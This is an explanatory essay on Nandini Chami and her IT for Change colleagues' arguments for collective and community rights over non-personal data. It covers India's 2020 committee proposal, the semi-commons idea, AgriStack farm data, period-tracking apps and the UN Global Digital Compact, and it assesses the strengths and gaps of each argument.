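# Nandini Chami on data constitutionalism and collective data rights

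## Who Nandini Chami is and the debate over who controls data

Nandini Chami is a researcher and policy advocate at IT for Change, a non-profit in Bengaluru, India. Much of Chami's work concerns the political economy of data, meaning who collects it and who gains from it. Data protection law mostly addresses these questions by giving each person rights over data about them. Chami believes that those rights cannot make the data economy fair, and that groups and publics need rights over data too.

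According to the organisation's *ITfC Leadership Team*, Chami is its Deputy Director and also a fellow who works on research and policy engagement. IT for Change's *Nandini Chami Curriculum Vitae* (2018) already lists her as Deputy Director. She studied urban and rural community development at the Tata Institute of Social Sciences in Mumbai. Her job also includes work outside data law, supporting Prakriye, a field centre that trains women's rights groups in digital tools and runs education programmes for rural adolescent girls. *Nandini Chami*, a contributor page from the German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, lists her research interests as data justice, inclusive platform economies, and gender and digital trade.

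She writes mostly with Anita Gurumurthy, a founding member and the Executive Director of IT for Change, who also sits on a UN working group on data governance. Her 2024 publications listed on IT for Change's *Nandini Chami* page include a chapter on global governance, written with Gurumurthy and Amay Korjan, and a policy brief, written with Rudraksh Lakra, on AgriStack, the Indian government's data system for farming. In the brief, Chami and Lakra call for binding rules on all farm data, whether or not it identifies a farmer.

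People at IT for Change publish a great deal, and not all of it represents Chami's views. Where she is a named author, the argument is hers, jointly with her co-authors. Where the credits mention her only for supporting or reviewing the work, they show that she was involved, but not that she agrees with every line. Texts by colleagues, or by the organisation without named authors, show the setting in which she works but are not evidence of her own position.

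### Personal and non-personal data

A taxi app records that a named passenger rode from home to a clinic at nine on Tuesday morning. That record is personal data because it relates to an identifiable person. The company can also use thousands of such records to work out how fast traffic moves on that road at nine. Once the traffic figures no longer identify any passengers, they are non-personal data. Other non-personal data, such as rainfall readings, was never about people.

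The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with the first kind. It lets people withdraw their data from a company or take it to a competitor. The right to take data elsewhere covers what people provide and what a company observes about them, but not the scores and inferences the company then derives. An expert committee noted this limit in the *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020) from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY).

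For the second kind, the EU has a regulation on free flow, which defines non-personal data as data other than personal data. Mishra and Agarwal (2026), in *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India*, point out that such definitions by exclusion are the norm. They give nobody in particular a claim to the traffic figures, so the company that has them keeps them. An EU expert group on online platforms, in a passage reproduced in IT for Change's *Input to EU's draft Data Governance Act*, found that firms in a position to collect data have "more or less exclusive control" of it through technology and contracts. The company also has a reason to anonymise as much data as it can, because individual rights no longer apply once people can't be identified from the data.

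### The case for community ownership

Chami's colleagues set out to fill this gap before India's government took it up. In *Economic Rights Over Data*, Singh and Vipra (2019) argued that individual rights cannot cover the valuable data because it is often aggregated or anonymised. They wanted communities to hold the primary economic rights over data that their members contribute to digital platforms. A community could be a nation, a city, a village, or a group of workers or traders. They saw this as urgent because they expected trade agreements with a doctrine of "global free flow of data" to lock in the present default, under which whoever collects the data owns it in practice.

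Singh and Gurumurthy (2021) developed the argument at length in a discussion draft, *Economic Governance of Data*. Chami is not a named author of either paper.

Their best argument concerns people who sell their own data. A taxi driver who sells a log of rides gives up very little and is paid very little, since a single log adds little to a large pool. But when a thousand drivers sell, the buyer learns how drivers as a class behave, perhaps including how low a fare they will accept. Drivers who sold nothing also face this better-informed buyer. The loss falls on the group, so giving each driver more freedom to sell makes it worse.

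Singh and Gurumurthy then extend the idea of a "data subject", the person whom data is about, to groups. The farmers of a district, for example, would have the first claim on data that describes them. Singh and Gurumurthy avoid the word "ownership" and call this claim "primary economic rights", which settle who decides when claims conflict. Collectors could still use the data and profit from it, as long as they do no harm to the community. The precedents are community claims to forests, water bodies and traditional knowledge, which the law already recognises. The semi-commons that Chami and Gurumurthy propose has a similar structure, mixing private use with shared access.

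Singh and Gurumurthy argue against letting the state take data by compulsory purchase, the way it takes land for a railway. They say that most data is nobody's property, and that a compulsory purchase would give the government full control at a time when many people fear a "data authoritarian state". In their view, public agencies may run the databases, but only as trustees for the community.

Companies reply that the data is a trade secret and that competitors can collect their own. Singh and Gurumurthy observe that these can hardly both be true, since data that anyone can collect is no secret. They add that it would be wasteful for every firm to measure the same city road, as it would be to run several electricity grids down one street. That seems right, but it is an argument for regulated access, and it would apply equally well if the road data described no community. The claim that a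 *community* should hold the right therefore has to rest on the point about harm to groups.

It also depends on there being a community, and it is unclear whether people whose anonymised records happen to be in the same dataset form one. Singh and Gurumurthy call this an important question but set it aside in a footnote.

The examples in IT for Change's input on the EU's draft Data Governance Act offer a partial answer. The organisation submitted the input under its own name, with Singh as the contact. One example is a group of patients with a rare disease. They know one another, share an interest in a treatment, and existed as a group before anybody built a dataset. Each patient can decide about their own records. Once a company has anonymised the records, though, individual rights give the patients no say in what happens to the pooled data, and a contract drawn up in advance cannot foresee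 every use. A collective right would give them that say.

The taxi example in the same text is less convincing. IT for Change suggests that Uber drivers with collective access to their data could "practically come to co-own" the platform by threatening to start a rival or supply one with data. The data would give drivers more bargaining power, but they would still need passengers and the money to run a competing service.

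The organisation had three main complaints about the draft Act. First, the Act provided only for voluntary sharing, and the largest technology companies have no reason to volunteer the data that gives them their chief advantage. They might even benefit by using the data that smaller firms shared, which IT for Change compared to the railways of British India carrying the country's resources out. Second, it objected to the term "data holders" for the bodies that have collected data, because giving rights to holders risked turning possession into something like legal title. Third, the draft allowed "data cooperatives" but gave them no collective right to exercise, so members could do little through one that they couldn't already do by talking to each other.

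The Data Governance Act now applies, and in December 2023 the EU adopted the Data Act, which deals with fair access to data and its use. IT for Change had expected the Data Act to deal mostly with industrial data that a machine's owner and a digital service provider generate together, which would still leave groups of ordinary people without a claim.

### India's proposal of 2020

India came closer to the colleagues' idea than Europe did. In September 2019 the ministry set up an eight-member committee under Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys. One of the colleagues, Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change, was a member. His later papers therefore partly defend a report he helped to write, which is a reason to treat their praise of it with caution.

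The committee published a first draft in July 2020. The draft would have let one company request another's raw data free of charge, so that companies could compete on more equal terms, according to *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*, a summary by the independent Indian research group PRS Legislative Research. The committee received more than 1,500 responses. Its revised version of December 2020 made no recommendation on sharing between businesses for business purposes and limited compulsory sharing to "high-value datasets", meaning datasets that serve the public good.

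MeitY's revised report starts from the premise that no individual can exercise rights over non-personal data, so a community can. The community has rights to benefit from the data and to be free of harm from it. The report defines community very broadly as "any group of people that are bound by common interests and purposes", including groups that exist only online.

The city-traffic example in the report shows how this would work:

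1. A public body or a non-profit offers to act as "data trustee" for a traffic dataset. It needs expressions of interest from a minimum number of community bodies, and a new Non-Personal Data Authority checks whether the trustee and the purpose are suitable.
2. The trustee asks the ride-hailing companies for a few fields, such as when and where rides start and end. A private company must supply selected raw fields and aggregate figures. It need not hand over complete raw datasets or anything it has inferred, and trade secrets are exempt.
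3. The company keeps its own copy. It can charge for preparing the data but not for having collected it. If it refuses, the Authority decides.
4. Any organisation registered in India may then ask the trustee for access. Individuals may not.

Large data businesses would also have to register and disclose what types of data they collect, so that trustees know what to ask for. The committee wanted all this in a new national law.

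Critics first objected to the role of the trustee. In *Exploring community data rights over non-personal data*, Aniruddh Nigam found the key terms, including "data trusts", so loosely defined that much of the scheme was unclear. Nigam, a research fellow at the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an Indian think tank, also thought the committee had assumed, without saying so, that whatever belongs to the community belongs to the state. The report's own examples partly support this. The health ministry could be trustee for data on diabetes, and a state government for data on the Meitei language. In another example, the trustee for a skills registry of every IT professional in the country could be NASSCOM, the technology industry's association, whose president sat on the committee. The employers' lobby would then be trustee for the workers' data.

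Nigam still wanted to keep community data rights as a way to demand a fairer distribution of the gains from data, but to rebuild the idea on firmer legal principles. Mishra and Agarwal similarly criticize Indian policy as a whole. They find that it treats non-personal data mainly as a national economic resource, leaves the role of intermediaries unclear, and pays too little attention to the power it gives government to compel sharing.

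The committee's proposals are also weak on privacy. Mishra and Agarwal stress that the line between personal and non-personal data moves with the technology. A table of food purchases may not identify anyone to a casual reader, but a government that can match it against other datasets may be able to identify a household, or at least a religious group. The committee knew about re-identification and proposed letting people opt out of having their data anonymised. But an opt-out protects only that person's record, not a minority whose habits show up in other people's records, and the report left "collective privacy" to be defined later. Although the committee itself considered the data risky, it proposed only light regulation. Organisations would be indemnified for security weaknesses if they fixed them quickly and followed standards, and they would audit their own compliance reports.

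### What became of the proposal by 2026

India never enacted the law. In February 2022 the ministry issued a different draft policy, which would have let the state sell anonymised and non-personal data that it had improved. According to the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, the plan to make money from the data drew strong criticism and the ministry took the draft down. In May MeitY released a successor, the *National Data Governance Framework Policy* (2022), with a programme to open non-personal datasets from government and private bodies to researchers and start-ups. The Deccan Herald reported that the new draft dropped the sale of data. At the start of 2026 Mishra and Agarwal still described India's framework as a work in progress, made up of government policies rather than binding legislation.

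The government's most senior civil servants approved a further framework, mainly about government data, on 15 May 2026. MeitY's *Interoperable & Integrated Government Databases* describes common standards, exchange platforms and a data-sharing policy for every ministry and state. The terms of reference for its supervising committee include safeguards, such as a ban on re-identification, but neither those terms nor the framework's four pillars mention community rights. The committee's listed members all come from public bodies, and industry associations may attend by special invitation.

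In October the ministry launched a handbook on sharing data to train AI systems. Under its scheme, developers send their models to the data, so an institution can let others train on its records without handing them over (Business Standard, *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training*, 2026). Contracts set the permissions, and the institution stays in control. India also passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. Its position is therefore now roughly the European one that its committee had hoped to improve on, in which a statute governs personal data and whoever holds other data controls it.

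## Collective rights over data and the semi-commons proposal

Community ownership of data requires a definition of the community, which the papers by Chami's colleagues never quite gave. In *Governing the Resource of Data* (2022), a working paper, Gurumurthy and Chami propose a collective right that depends less on that definition. Under this arrangement, which they call a semi-commons, whoever collects data could keep using it but would lose the power to exclude others. The aim is "distributive integrity", roughly a fair distribution of access to data and of the gains from it.

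### The argument for a semi-commons

Gurumurthy and Chami's argument starts from the same gap in European law, which leaves non-personal data to whoever collects it. In *Governing the abstract object of data*, their 2021 summary of the argument, they object that nobody asks whether the people whose records were anonymised have an economic claim to the data.

This matters because non-personal data can be harmful. *Who should govern our data?*, Joan Sony Cherian's summary of the 2022 paper for The Hindu, repeats the paper's example of a smart home. A manufacturer can combine readings from energy meters and temperature and motion sensors with other datasets to infer how a household behaves and profile it, even though the readings themselves seem to reveal nothing personal.

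One popular remedy is data stewardship, in which people pool data and agree on who may use it. The EU's "data altruism organisations" and the World Economic Forum's Data for Common Purpose initiative are examples. Gurumurthy and Chami think such schemes make data ownership more unequal. Using pooled data takes advanced infrastructure, which most countries in the Global South lack, so the firms that already have the most data and computing power are likely to gain the most.

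Another remedy is to govern data by the rules that villages use for shared forests or water. Those rules depend on knowing who belongs to the village and who can decide for it, but data is intangible, and one dataset can belong to many communities at once. For example, a log of taxi rides concerns the drivers, their passengers, the people who live along the routes and the city, and these groups may want different things from it.

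The taxi log is also a problem for simple community ownership. In *Data Sharing Requires a Data Commons Framework Law*, Singh and Gurumurthy (2020) had proposed treating much aggregate non-personal data as a "common pool resource", the economists' term for resources, such as fisheries, that many people draw on. But if four communities have a claim to the same log, giving "the community" the primary right does not settle who decides. In their work together, Gurumurthy and Chami keep the collective claim but do not assign it to a single collective owner.

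### Why stronger individual rights would not be enough

Stricter consent rules and larger fines could strengthen individual rights, but better consent would not fix the problem in an example from the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Viljoen imagines Adam, a former gang member who regrets his past. Adam posts photographs of his tattoos on a site for tattoo enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the site and trains a recognition tool on the pictures. The police use the tool and detain Ben, who has the same tattoo.

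Adam shared his data freely and approves of the result. Ben may never have dealt with the company, so a right over his own data does not help him.

Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company "vertical" and the relation between Adam and Ben "horizontal". Privacy law deals almost entirely with vertical relations. Horizontal relations connect the population whose data a company collects with the population on which it uses what it has learned. The effect on Ben is the same whether the crucial photograph came from Adam or from a stranger. Inferences about people like Ben are what make the photographs valuable to the company, so the effect on him is not an accidental by-product, like smoke from a factory.

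This is a better argument for the first step in Gurumurthy and Chami's case than the ones they give in their summary, but it fits their remedy less well. Viljoen objects that data can create or deepen social inequality, and wants democratic control over what companies collect and why. A right of access does not help Ben. If the law opened the tattoo photographs to three more companies, he would face a risk from four companies instead of one. A semi-commons therefore needs rules about use as well as access.

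### Three layers, and who may obtain what

Gurumurthy and Chami divide data into three layers. The physical layer is the infrastructure that captures the data, such as a rain gauge and the network it sends readings to. The syntactic layer is the machine-readable dataset, which for the rain gauge is a file of times and measurements. The semantic layer is the information itself, such as how much rain fell on Tuesday.

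A company that owns a rain gauge and keeps its data file can stop anyone else from learning what the file records. Gurumurthy and Chami want the law to stop control of the gauge (the physical layer) and the file (the syntactic layer) from becoming an exclusive right to the information (the semantic layer). The case for this is that the company did not make the rain, and one person's use of the measurements leaves no less for others. But the company paid for the gauge, so the scheme has to leave it some reward.

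It does this with two legal entitlements. A data holder, whether private, public or charitable, has a non-exclusive right to the "base layer", meaning the raw data it has collected. It may use that data and profit from it. Data seekers have a matching right of access, and its extent depends on who they are. Cherian sets out the classes as follows:

| Data seeker | What they may obtain | Condition |
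|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Their personal data, and non-personal data | They are the data subjects |
| Public agencies | Raw and aggregate non-personal data that private companies hold | A legitimate public policy function, with specific legislation behind it ("authority access") |
| Private firms | Raw and aggregate non-personal data | Conditions that fit the country's wider economic and social policies |

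The holder must irreversibly anonymise aggregate data before anyone shares it. The row for private firms is the vaguest, and it covers the cases where most commercial disputes would arise.

The authors cite Barcelona as a working example. The city is building a publicly funded data commons, to which residents use cryptographic tools to contribute data on their own terms. Local companies and co-operatives can draw on that data. Barcelona shows that a city can build the infrastructure for a commons, but because its residents choose to contribute, it provides little evidence about whether a government could make an unwilling company open its data.

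### Farm data as a worked example

The scheme is easier to judge when applied to AgriStack, India's farm-data system, for which Gurumurthy, Chami and Lakra (2025) recommend rules in *Designing an effective data-sharing framework for AgriStack*. (IT for Change lists the brief under 2024, but the document is dated May 2025.) The brief does not use the term "semi-commons", so matching its rules to the classes above is an illustration. The harvesting company below is hypothetical.

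Suppose a smallholder pays a company to harvest a field, and the company's machine logs soil moisture. The machine is the physical layer, the log is the syntactic layer, and the state of the soil is the semantic layer. Gurumurthy and colleagues point out that under the EU's Data Act, farmers have a claim to such data only if they own or lease the equipment. This smallholder only hired a service, so they would have no claim to the data.

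The brief would make the farmer a "data originator", someone whose actions lead to the creation of data, whether or not the data is personal. The rights that follow are specific:

- The farmer may obtain the soil log, along with whatever metadata is necessary to understand it.
- No contract can sign these rights away, and one blanket consent cannot cover every later use.
- The farmer may take past and live data to a competing service, including "essential inferences" that the company has drawn from it.
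- Rights over non-personal data belong to the farm unit and not to a person, so they continue when the farm changes hands.

Linking the rights to the land is neat, but it leaves open whether an owner or a tenant would exercise them.

A state agriculture department might want the same log after a crop failure. The brief asks AgriStack's designers to consider compulsory sharing in such cases, which would correspond to authority access. This sharing would go further than the Data Act, which limits compulsory access by public bodies to emergencies and narrowly defined tasks. It would also include inferences that intellectual property law might otherwise protect.

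A start-up that wanted logs from thousands of fields to design crop insurance would apply to a new regulator, the Agriculture Data Access Board, for a permit lasting at most five years. The board would weigh the risks to rights and to the public interest, possibly with farmers' organisations on the panel, and the start-up would have to explain how its model avoids discriminatory profiling. If the start-up improved the data, it would have to return the improved version to the pool. Gurumurthy and colleagues insist on this because most of AgriStack's early data will come from government, and they do not want the public to subsidise private products that do little for farmers.

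Asking each farmer for consent may be impractical when a company uses thousands of logs for research. For such "secondary" uses, the brief would instead give the public a right to information, consultation and continuing scrutiny, modelled on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental decisions. Its reason, which is close to Viljoen's, is that a service can affect a farmer whose data was never in the dataset.

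The problem the brief describes extends beyond Europe's rules. Agricultural technology firms often claim proprietary rights over farm data through contracts and platform terms, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute's *Beyond the algorithm*.

### Who counts as the community?

A semi-commons bases access on the seeker's role and purpose, so it can work without deciding which community owns a dataset. But someone still has to speak for the people the data affects. For farmers, the brief suggests Farmer Producer Organisations, which already represent growers collectively and could manage access requests on their members' behalf.

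That is a sensible choice, and few other groups have anything like it. In *Through thick and thin*, Fia and van Maanen (2025) complain that writers on data commons use "community" for almost any set of people. They distinguish "thick" communities, which have dense ties and shared values, from "thin" ones, which rest on contracts and are easy to leave. They call it "community-washing" when a policy credits a thin group with the trust and solidarity of a thick one. They cite Sidewalk Toronto, a failed plan that assumed all of a city's residents had the same interests in data. People like Ben form an even thinner group, since they may have only a tattoo in common.

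In thick communities, the problem is instead that rules based on a group's dominant features can harm its minorities. For example, an association of landholding farmers might poorly represent the labourers who work their fields.

Gurumurthy and Chami could reply that a community need not exist before a commons does. Fia and van Maanen recount a debate in which the political economist Elinor Ostrom argued that government policy can start a commons and that shared understanding can grow as people run it. If so, consultation over AgriStack might help create the farming public being consulted. But Ostrom also thought that a commons needs some real community to last, so this would only delay the need for one.

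Indigenous Peoples are the clearest case of a group that already holds rights and was not created by a dataset. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a draft study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, bases their authority over data on their right to self-determination. They do not have to show that they contributed to a company's profits. IT for Change made a submission to the study as an organisation, and the Mechanism cites it when noting that availability, relevance and cost have long limited Indigenous Peoples' access to their own data.

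Even here, the boundaries are hard to draw. The Mechanism counts as Indigenous data anything that is about Indigenous Peoples, comes from them or may affect them. Measurements of a river could qualify, but they would also matter to farmers downstream. Governments also disagree about whom to count. Norway does not break down its statistics by ethnicity, partly because of past misuse, and the Sami do not control the information that various studies have gathered on them.

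A deeper conflict with the semi-commons is that Indigenous Peoples claim the authority to refuse access to data as well as to obtain it. Communities that gather data with the Indigenous Navigator, a set of monitoring tools, decide whether to publish it. Gurumurthy and Chami's scheme, as Cherian describes it, gives every holder only non-exclusive rights. Applied literally, it could force an Indigenous archive to open its records to outsiders. An exemption would solve this, but other communities would then ask why they could not refuse too.

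### Anonymisation, incentives and surveillance

The smart-home example raises a problem for the semi-commons proposal. If harmless-looking readings can reveal a household's habits when combined with other data, then every dataset the law opens gives profilers more material. The proposal relies on irreversible anonymisation to prevent this, but such anonymisation is hard to achieve.

Even when anonymisation works, it can leave a group exposed. In *Forging a Social Contract for Data*, a newspaper article of March 2022, Gurumurthy and Chami warned that processing anonymised data can seriously threaten "group privacy". For example, a lender could learn from anonymised data that small farms in a dry district tend to default, and then charge all of them more. The AgriStack brief addresses this risk through controls on use. The regulator would screen proposals for discriminatory profiling before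 releasing data, and could forbid uses that hurt farmers. This is a better safeguard than anonymisation alone, though it depends on the regulator spotting the harm in advance.

Companies worry that they would have less reason to pay for collecting data if rivals could demand it. They would still keep their own copy, their head start and whatever they build from the data. Much valuable data is also a by-product of a service they would run anyway, such as the car locations a ride-hailing firm needs to operate. The objection is stronger for data that companies must pay specifically to gather, such as readings from soil sensors. Cherian mentions a warning from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, that private AI firms would show limited interest in farming because profits there are low. The semi-commons could help by making data cheaper for new entrants, but with such thin margins,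 a duty to share might also deter some firms from collecting it at all. Letting holders recover part of the cost of collection, or exempting small firms as the Data Act does for compulsory public access, would reduce this deterrent.

The proposal would also give the state a right to data that it does not have now. Gurumurthy and Chami want the state to act as a trustee with a duty to promote the public good. In their 2022 article, they criticised a draft Indian policy for treating agencies as "owners" of the data they collect, free to decide what to release without consulting anyone. Authorities would need specific legislation to access data, and the AgriStack brief adds the proportionality test from the Indian Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment, which requires an intrusion to have a legal basis and be narrowly tailored to its purpose.

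These are real limits, but a government with a majority can pass the legislation it needs. India's data protection law already exempts personal data in certain public records, including land and crop registers. IFPRI warns that digital farming systems can expose smallholders to unaccountable surveillance, and it includes public agencies among those gaining power. The brief's reply to this objection is its weakest, because it would give the Agriculture Data Access Board a basis in law without explaining how to keep the board independent of the government that runs AgriStack.

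### Derived data and intelligence

Opening the base layer gives a competitor only the raw data. The harvesting company's main asset may be a model that predicts yields, trained on many fields over many seasons. A start-up with the same soil logs would still need the skill and computing power to build its own model.

Gurumurthy and Chami acknowledged this gap in 2021, writing that derived data and intelligence, the insights and predictions that companies produce from raw data, need further conceptual and legal work. The omission is serious by their own account of the market. In the 2022 article, they argued that competition law fails because the first platforms entrench themselves through an "intelligence advantage". Yet India's 2020 proposal, the model they praised in that article, exempted inferred data, so it would open up raw data but leave this advantage largely intact.

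The AgriStack brief goes somewhat further, by letting farmers take essential inferences to another provider and by raising the possibility of compulsory public access to inferred data. It also includes a right for farmers to benefit when others innovate with their data. But apart from unspecified permit fees, it has no mechanism for valuing that benefit or deciding who should pay it. It also gives farmers no individual or collective claim to the model itself. Gurumurthy and Chami look for a fuller answer beyond data-sharing law, in the economy as a whole, including a multilateral framework for what they call "global data constitutionalism".

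## Data sovereignty and constitutional principles for data

A semi-commons would settle who can access data, but people could still disagree about what to use it for. In *Beyond data bodies*, Gurumurthy and Chami (2022) argue that the public should decide this democratically, and they treat that power as a form of data sovereignty. Their case study is the market for menstrual-tracking apps.

### Period-tracking apps and the limits of opting out

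A period-tracking app collects details of a user's cycle, health and sex life, and uses them to make predictions. Privacy International, a campaign group that audits these apps, found that the women's health app Maya notified Facebook whenever somebody opened it. Maya also began sharing data before the user had agreed to its privacy policy.

Many feminist writers respond that data about a body deserves the same protection as the body. An app can apply this principle by storing all its data on the user's phone and sending none to the company. Gurumurthy and Chami list a 2021 study of the market, which Chami co-wrote, among the works in favour of this design.

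In the 2022 paper, Gurumurthy and Chami accept it as a starting point but argue that it isn't enough. If a woman never installs a period-tracking app, the company behind it still has the records of a million others, and from these it may learn which changes in sleep or shopping tend to come before a pregnancy. An advertiser can then apply that pattern to her shopping, even though the pattern didn't depend on her data. Viljoen's tattoo case involves the same kind of inference, about gang membership instead of pregnancy. Gurumurthy and Chami add that as sensors spread into homes and workplaces, even giving up internet platforms altogether would not let her avoid such inferences.

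The argument is sound but limited. Gurumurthy and Chami document no case of this happening to a non-user, and the advertiser also needs some data about the woman herself, so strict limits on the sale of shopping records would help her. Storing data on the phone would work much better if the law required it of every app, because no company would then have pooled records to learn from. Such a law would bind everyone rather than leave the choice to each person, which supports their view that control has to be collective. It would also deprive medical researchers of the pooled records. Gurumurthy and Chami describe the task as balancing each person's autonomy over how much to share with the public's interest in access.

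They are also doubtful about making data more inclusive. They cite research that found period-tracking apps assume users are heterosexual and cisgender, which leaves others feeling excluded. An app that dropped the assumption would serve those people better, but the same company would hold richer data about more people. They compare this to Singles' Day, the shopping festival run by the Chinese company Alibaba. It challenges the couples' culture of Valentine's Day, but it also makes single people easier for the company to understand as customers.

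### Three meanings of data sovereignty

In data protection law, sovereignty usually means a person's control over their own data, through consent and privacy rights. Governments more often use the word to mean a state's authority over data generated on its territory, including the power to regulate what crosses the border. Gurumurthy and Chami think both meanings leave out a people's right to decide democratically what purposes data and the intelligence drawn from it should serve.

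A state can have sovereignty over data without its people having a say in how the data is used. Suppose India required every period-tracking company to keep Indian users' data in the country and share it with Indian start-ups. The government would gain control over a resource, but the start-ups could still sell the same advertising. If the public had a say, it might decide that the pooled records should be used for research on painful periods and never for advertising.

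Gurumurthy and Chami suggest several bodies that could put such decisions into practice. Data trusts could manage the records of patients in public hospitals. Groups of volunteers could pool data for open science under their own rules. Health data co-operatives could provide local services, possibly including their own period-tracking app. Gurumurthy and Chami also want governments to build public health data systems, because they fear that commercial apps give states an excuse to neglect their duty to produce health knowledge.

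They want to avoid cases like Facebook's Covid-19 health survey, which the company ran in more than 67 countries in partnership with American universities and with advice from the World Health Organization. Facebook published aggregate findings, but anyone who wanted the detailed data needed approval from both Facebook and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so a private company could veto access to data that health ministries might need.

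A local body can misuse that kind of veto too. Gurumurthy and Chami warn that data collectives need rules against "elite capture" and "local patriarchies". In a village health co-operative, for instance, a committee of senior men could decide who sees records of contraception or abortion. A woman in that village might reasonably prefer a distant company to a committee that includes her father-in-law. Gurumurthy and Chami call for safeguards but don't design any, which is a serious gap in a proposal about reproductive health.

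### What "constitutional" adds

Gurumurthy and Chami want some principles to apply before negotiations begin, because a co-operative can decide how to use its members' data but can't rewrite a trade agreement. These principles would bind both states and companies, so that neither could quietly decide who benefits from data through a trade deal, a technical standard or terms and conditions.

The Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement on biodiversity, gives countries rights over their genetic resources and a fair share of the benefits from their use. The rules of genetic databases have unintentionally made the treaty largely ineffective. Laboratories can now read a plant's genetic sequence and upload it to a global network of databases that gives everyone free access, including anonymous users. A drug company can then work from the sequence without dealing with the country the plant came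 from. Gurumurthy and Chami, who use this example in their 2024 writing on the UN, acknowledge that the free-access policy began as a way to promote open science.

The example supports the case for higher principles, since a binding rule on benefit-sharing could cover the databases as well as the plants. It also shows how hard such principles are to enforce, because the countries concerned already had a treaty in their favour.

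The constitutional wording dates from 2021, when Gurumurthy and Chami introduced "global data constitutionalism" in their summary of the semi-commons as a way to reverse what they call digital colonialism. The term appears only in the last sentence of the argument, and they list no principles for it.

*Towards a Global Digital Constitutionalism* (2021), an article in the journal *Development*, sets out the wider idea. It starts from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process of 2003 to 2005 that set the terms for governing the internet. It argues that global digital governance was now "in shambles", with smaller groups of countries making rules among themselves and companies making others in the name of technical standards. In its view, the UN Secretary-General's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation had failed to deal with this. It urges the UN to abandon its soft approach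 to corporate rule-making and adopt a "transformative global constitutionalism".

That agenda covers digital governance as a whole, and the version specific to data is much less developed. Its content has to come mostly from their other work: non-exclusive rights for data holders, conditional access for others, and collective claims to the benefits. They offer negotiators a direction but no draft charter, and they do not say which principle prevails when two conflict or which court would decide.

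A national constitution can supply some of these missing parts. Article 39(b) of India's constitution directs the state to distribute control of "the material resources of the community" for the common good. Courts cannot enforce it directly, but Article 31C protects laws that carry it out from certain challenges based on equality or freedom of trade. Courts have accepted land, coal plants and radio spectrum as material resources, and IT for Change's *Constitutionalising Data Redistribution* argues for adding data. If data counted, a data-sharing law could survive a lawsuit from the companies it affected. According to its annual report *Digital Economy and Data Governance*, the organisation had already told India's committee on non-personal data that a "constitutional directive rights framework" should govern data. Neither text is evidence of Chami's own view.

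The argument became harder to make in 2024, when India's Supreme Court held in *Property Owners' Association v. State of Maharashtra* that not every privately owned resource is a "material resource of the community" under Article 39(b) of the Constitution. Relevant factors include the resource's scarcity and the effects of its concentration in private hands. The argument is weak on scarcity, since anyone can copy data, but stronger on concentration.

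### The Global Digital Compact

The UN had meanwhile begun work on the Global Digital Compact, its framework for digital cooperation. In an early article for Global Policy Forum, Gurumurthy and Chami were unsure whether it could make up for the lack of a "global home" for digital policy. In 2024 they wrote three commentaries on it, two as a pair and one with colleagues, which contain most of what they have said about how constitutional principles might come about.

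Gurumurthy, Chami, Shreeja Sen and Merrin Muhammed Ashraf viewed the first full draft more favourably than might be expected. In April they wrote for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, that a "human rights-based digital constitutionalism" underlay the text, pointing to founding principles that included equal participation, sustainable development and human rights law. They also welcomed a proposed UN service to advise governments and companies on human rights, because they thought a binding agreement on new rights in data and AI was unlikely soon.

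They objected to the draft's economics. It treated more data flow as good for every country, although the United States and China accounted for about 90 per cent of the market value of the largest platforms. Countries without the capacity to build on data would keep supplying it and buying back the products made from it. The draft also proposed data commons without specifying who would govern them, and it gave little attention to collective economic rights. It did not address how overlapping communities might decide together about the same data, the problem the semi-commons was meant to avoid.

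By August negotiators had reached a fourth revision, and Gurumurthy and Chami's criticism had become harsher. In *Global Digital Compact: Back-sliding to a Failed Free-market Playbook?*, published on the commentary site Bot Populi, they accused the negotiators of relying on private investment for infrastructure and of reducing human rights to privacy and individual freedoms. They also objected to the "multistakeholder" approach, in which companies and civil society take part alongside governments, because the text did not specify who could legitimately participate.

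Gurumurthy and Chami's most original criticism is of how the Compact uses the term "interoperability". Computer systems are interoperable when they use common formats and can exchange data. The Compact extended the term to data governance, so that different countries' rules would fit together and data could flow between them. Gurumurthy and Chami think this treats a political problem as an engineering one. Countries disagree about what counts as sensitive data because they disagree about privacy and commerce, and a common benchmark could lower protection everywhere to the weakest level. It would also cover mainly personal data and leave aside who profits when data crosses a border.

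They have a point, but differing rules have costs too. Unlike a large platform, a small software exporter in Nairobi cannot afford lawyers in 100 countries, so some common rules might help the firms they want to protect.

They asked for a "binding human rights-based global digital constitutionalism". Their specific proposals included public money for digital infrastructure, partly from the Secretary-General's proposed tax on platform companies, and a publicly funded AI research institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. They also wanted each country to remain free to set its own policy on cross-border data.

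Countries' policy autonomy is in tension with the call for a binding constitutionalism, which would limit what governments may do. The two are compatible if the binding rules set a minimum, such as a community's right to benefit from its data, and leave countries free to decide the rest. Gurumurthy and Chami seem to intend this, since they ask for shared norms as well as specific rules for different countries and sectors, but they do not say what the minimum should be.

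Member states adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024. It set up a working group under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development to recommend principles for data governance, including ways to share the benefits of data. In October, in *The Global Digital Compact is Here*, Gurumurthy and Chami called this attempt to begin a "global constitutionalism" for data "laudable" but still objected to interoperability as a goal. They urged civil society groups to make "data justice" the theme of the discussions and to keep large technology companies from capturing the working group. IT for Change later made submissions to the group.

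The October article also comes closest to defining a constitutional right over data. Gurumurthy and Chami argue that existing human rights need more specific rights to support them. The right to privacy requires data protection and encryption. The right to decent work requires that workers can find out how an algorithm manages them. The right to science requires a right to benefit collectively from the data commons. Deriving the collective claim from a right that states have already recognised is a better strategy than asking them to accept a new one, but it leaves open who the claimant is and how large the benefit should be.

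IT for Change has since applied the constitutional language to AI. After the UN's twenty-year review of WSIS, it called for "an international AI constitution" in *The road from WSIS to WSIS+20*, which lists no individual author.

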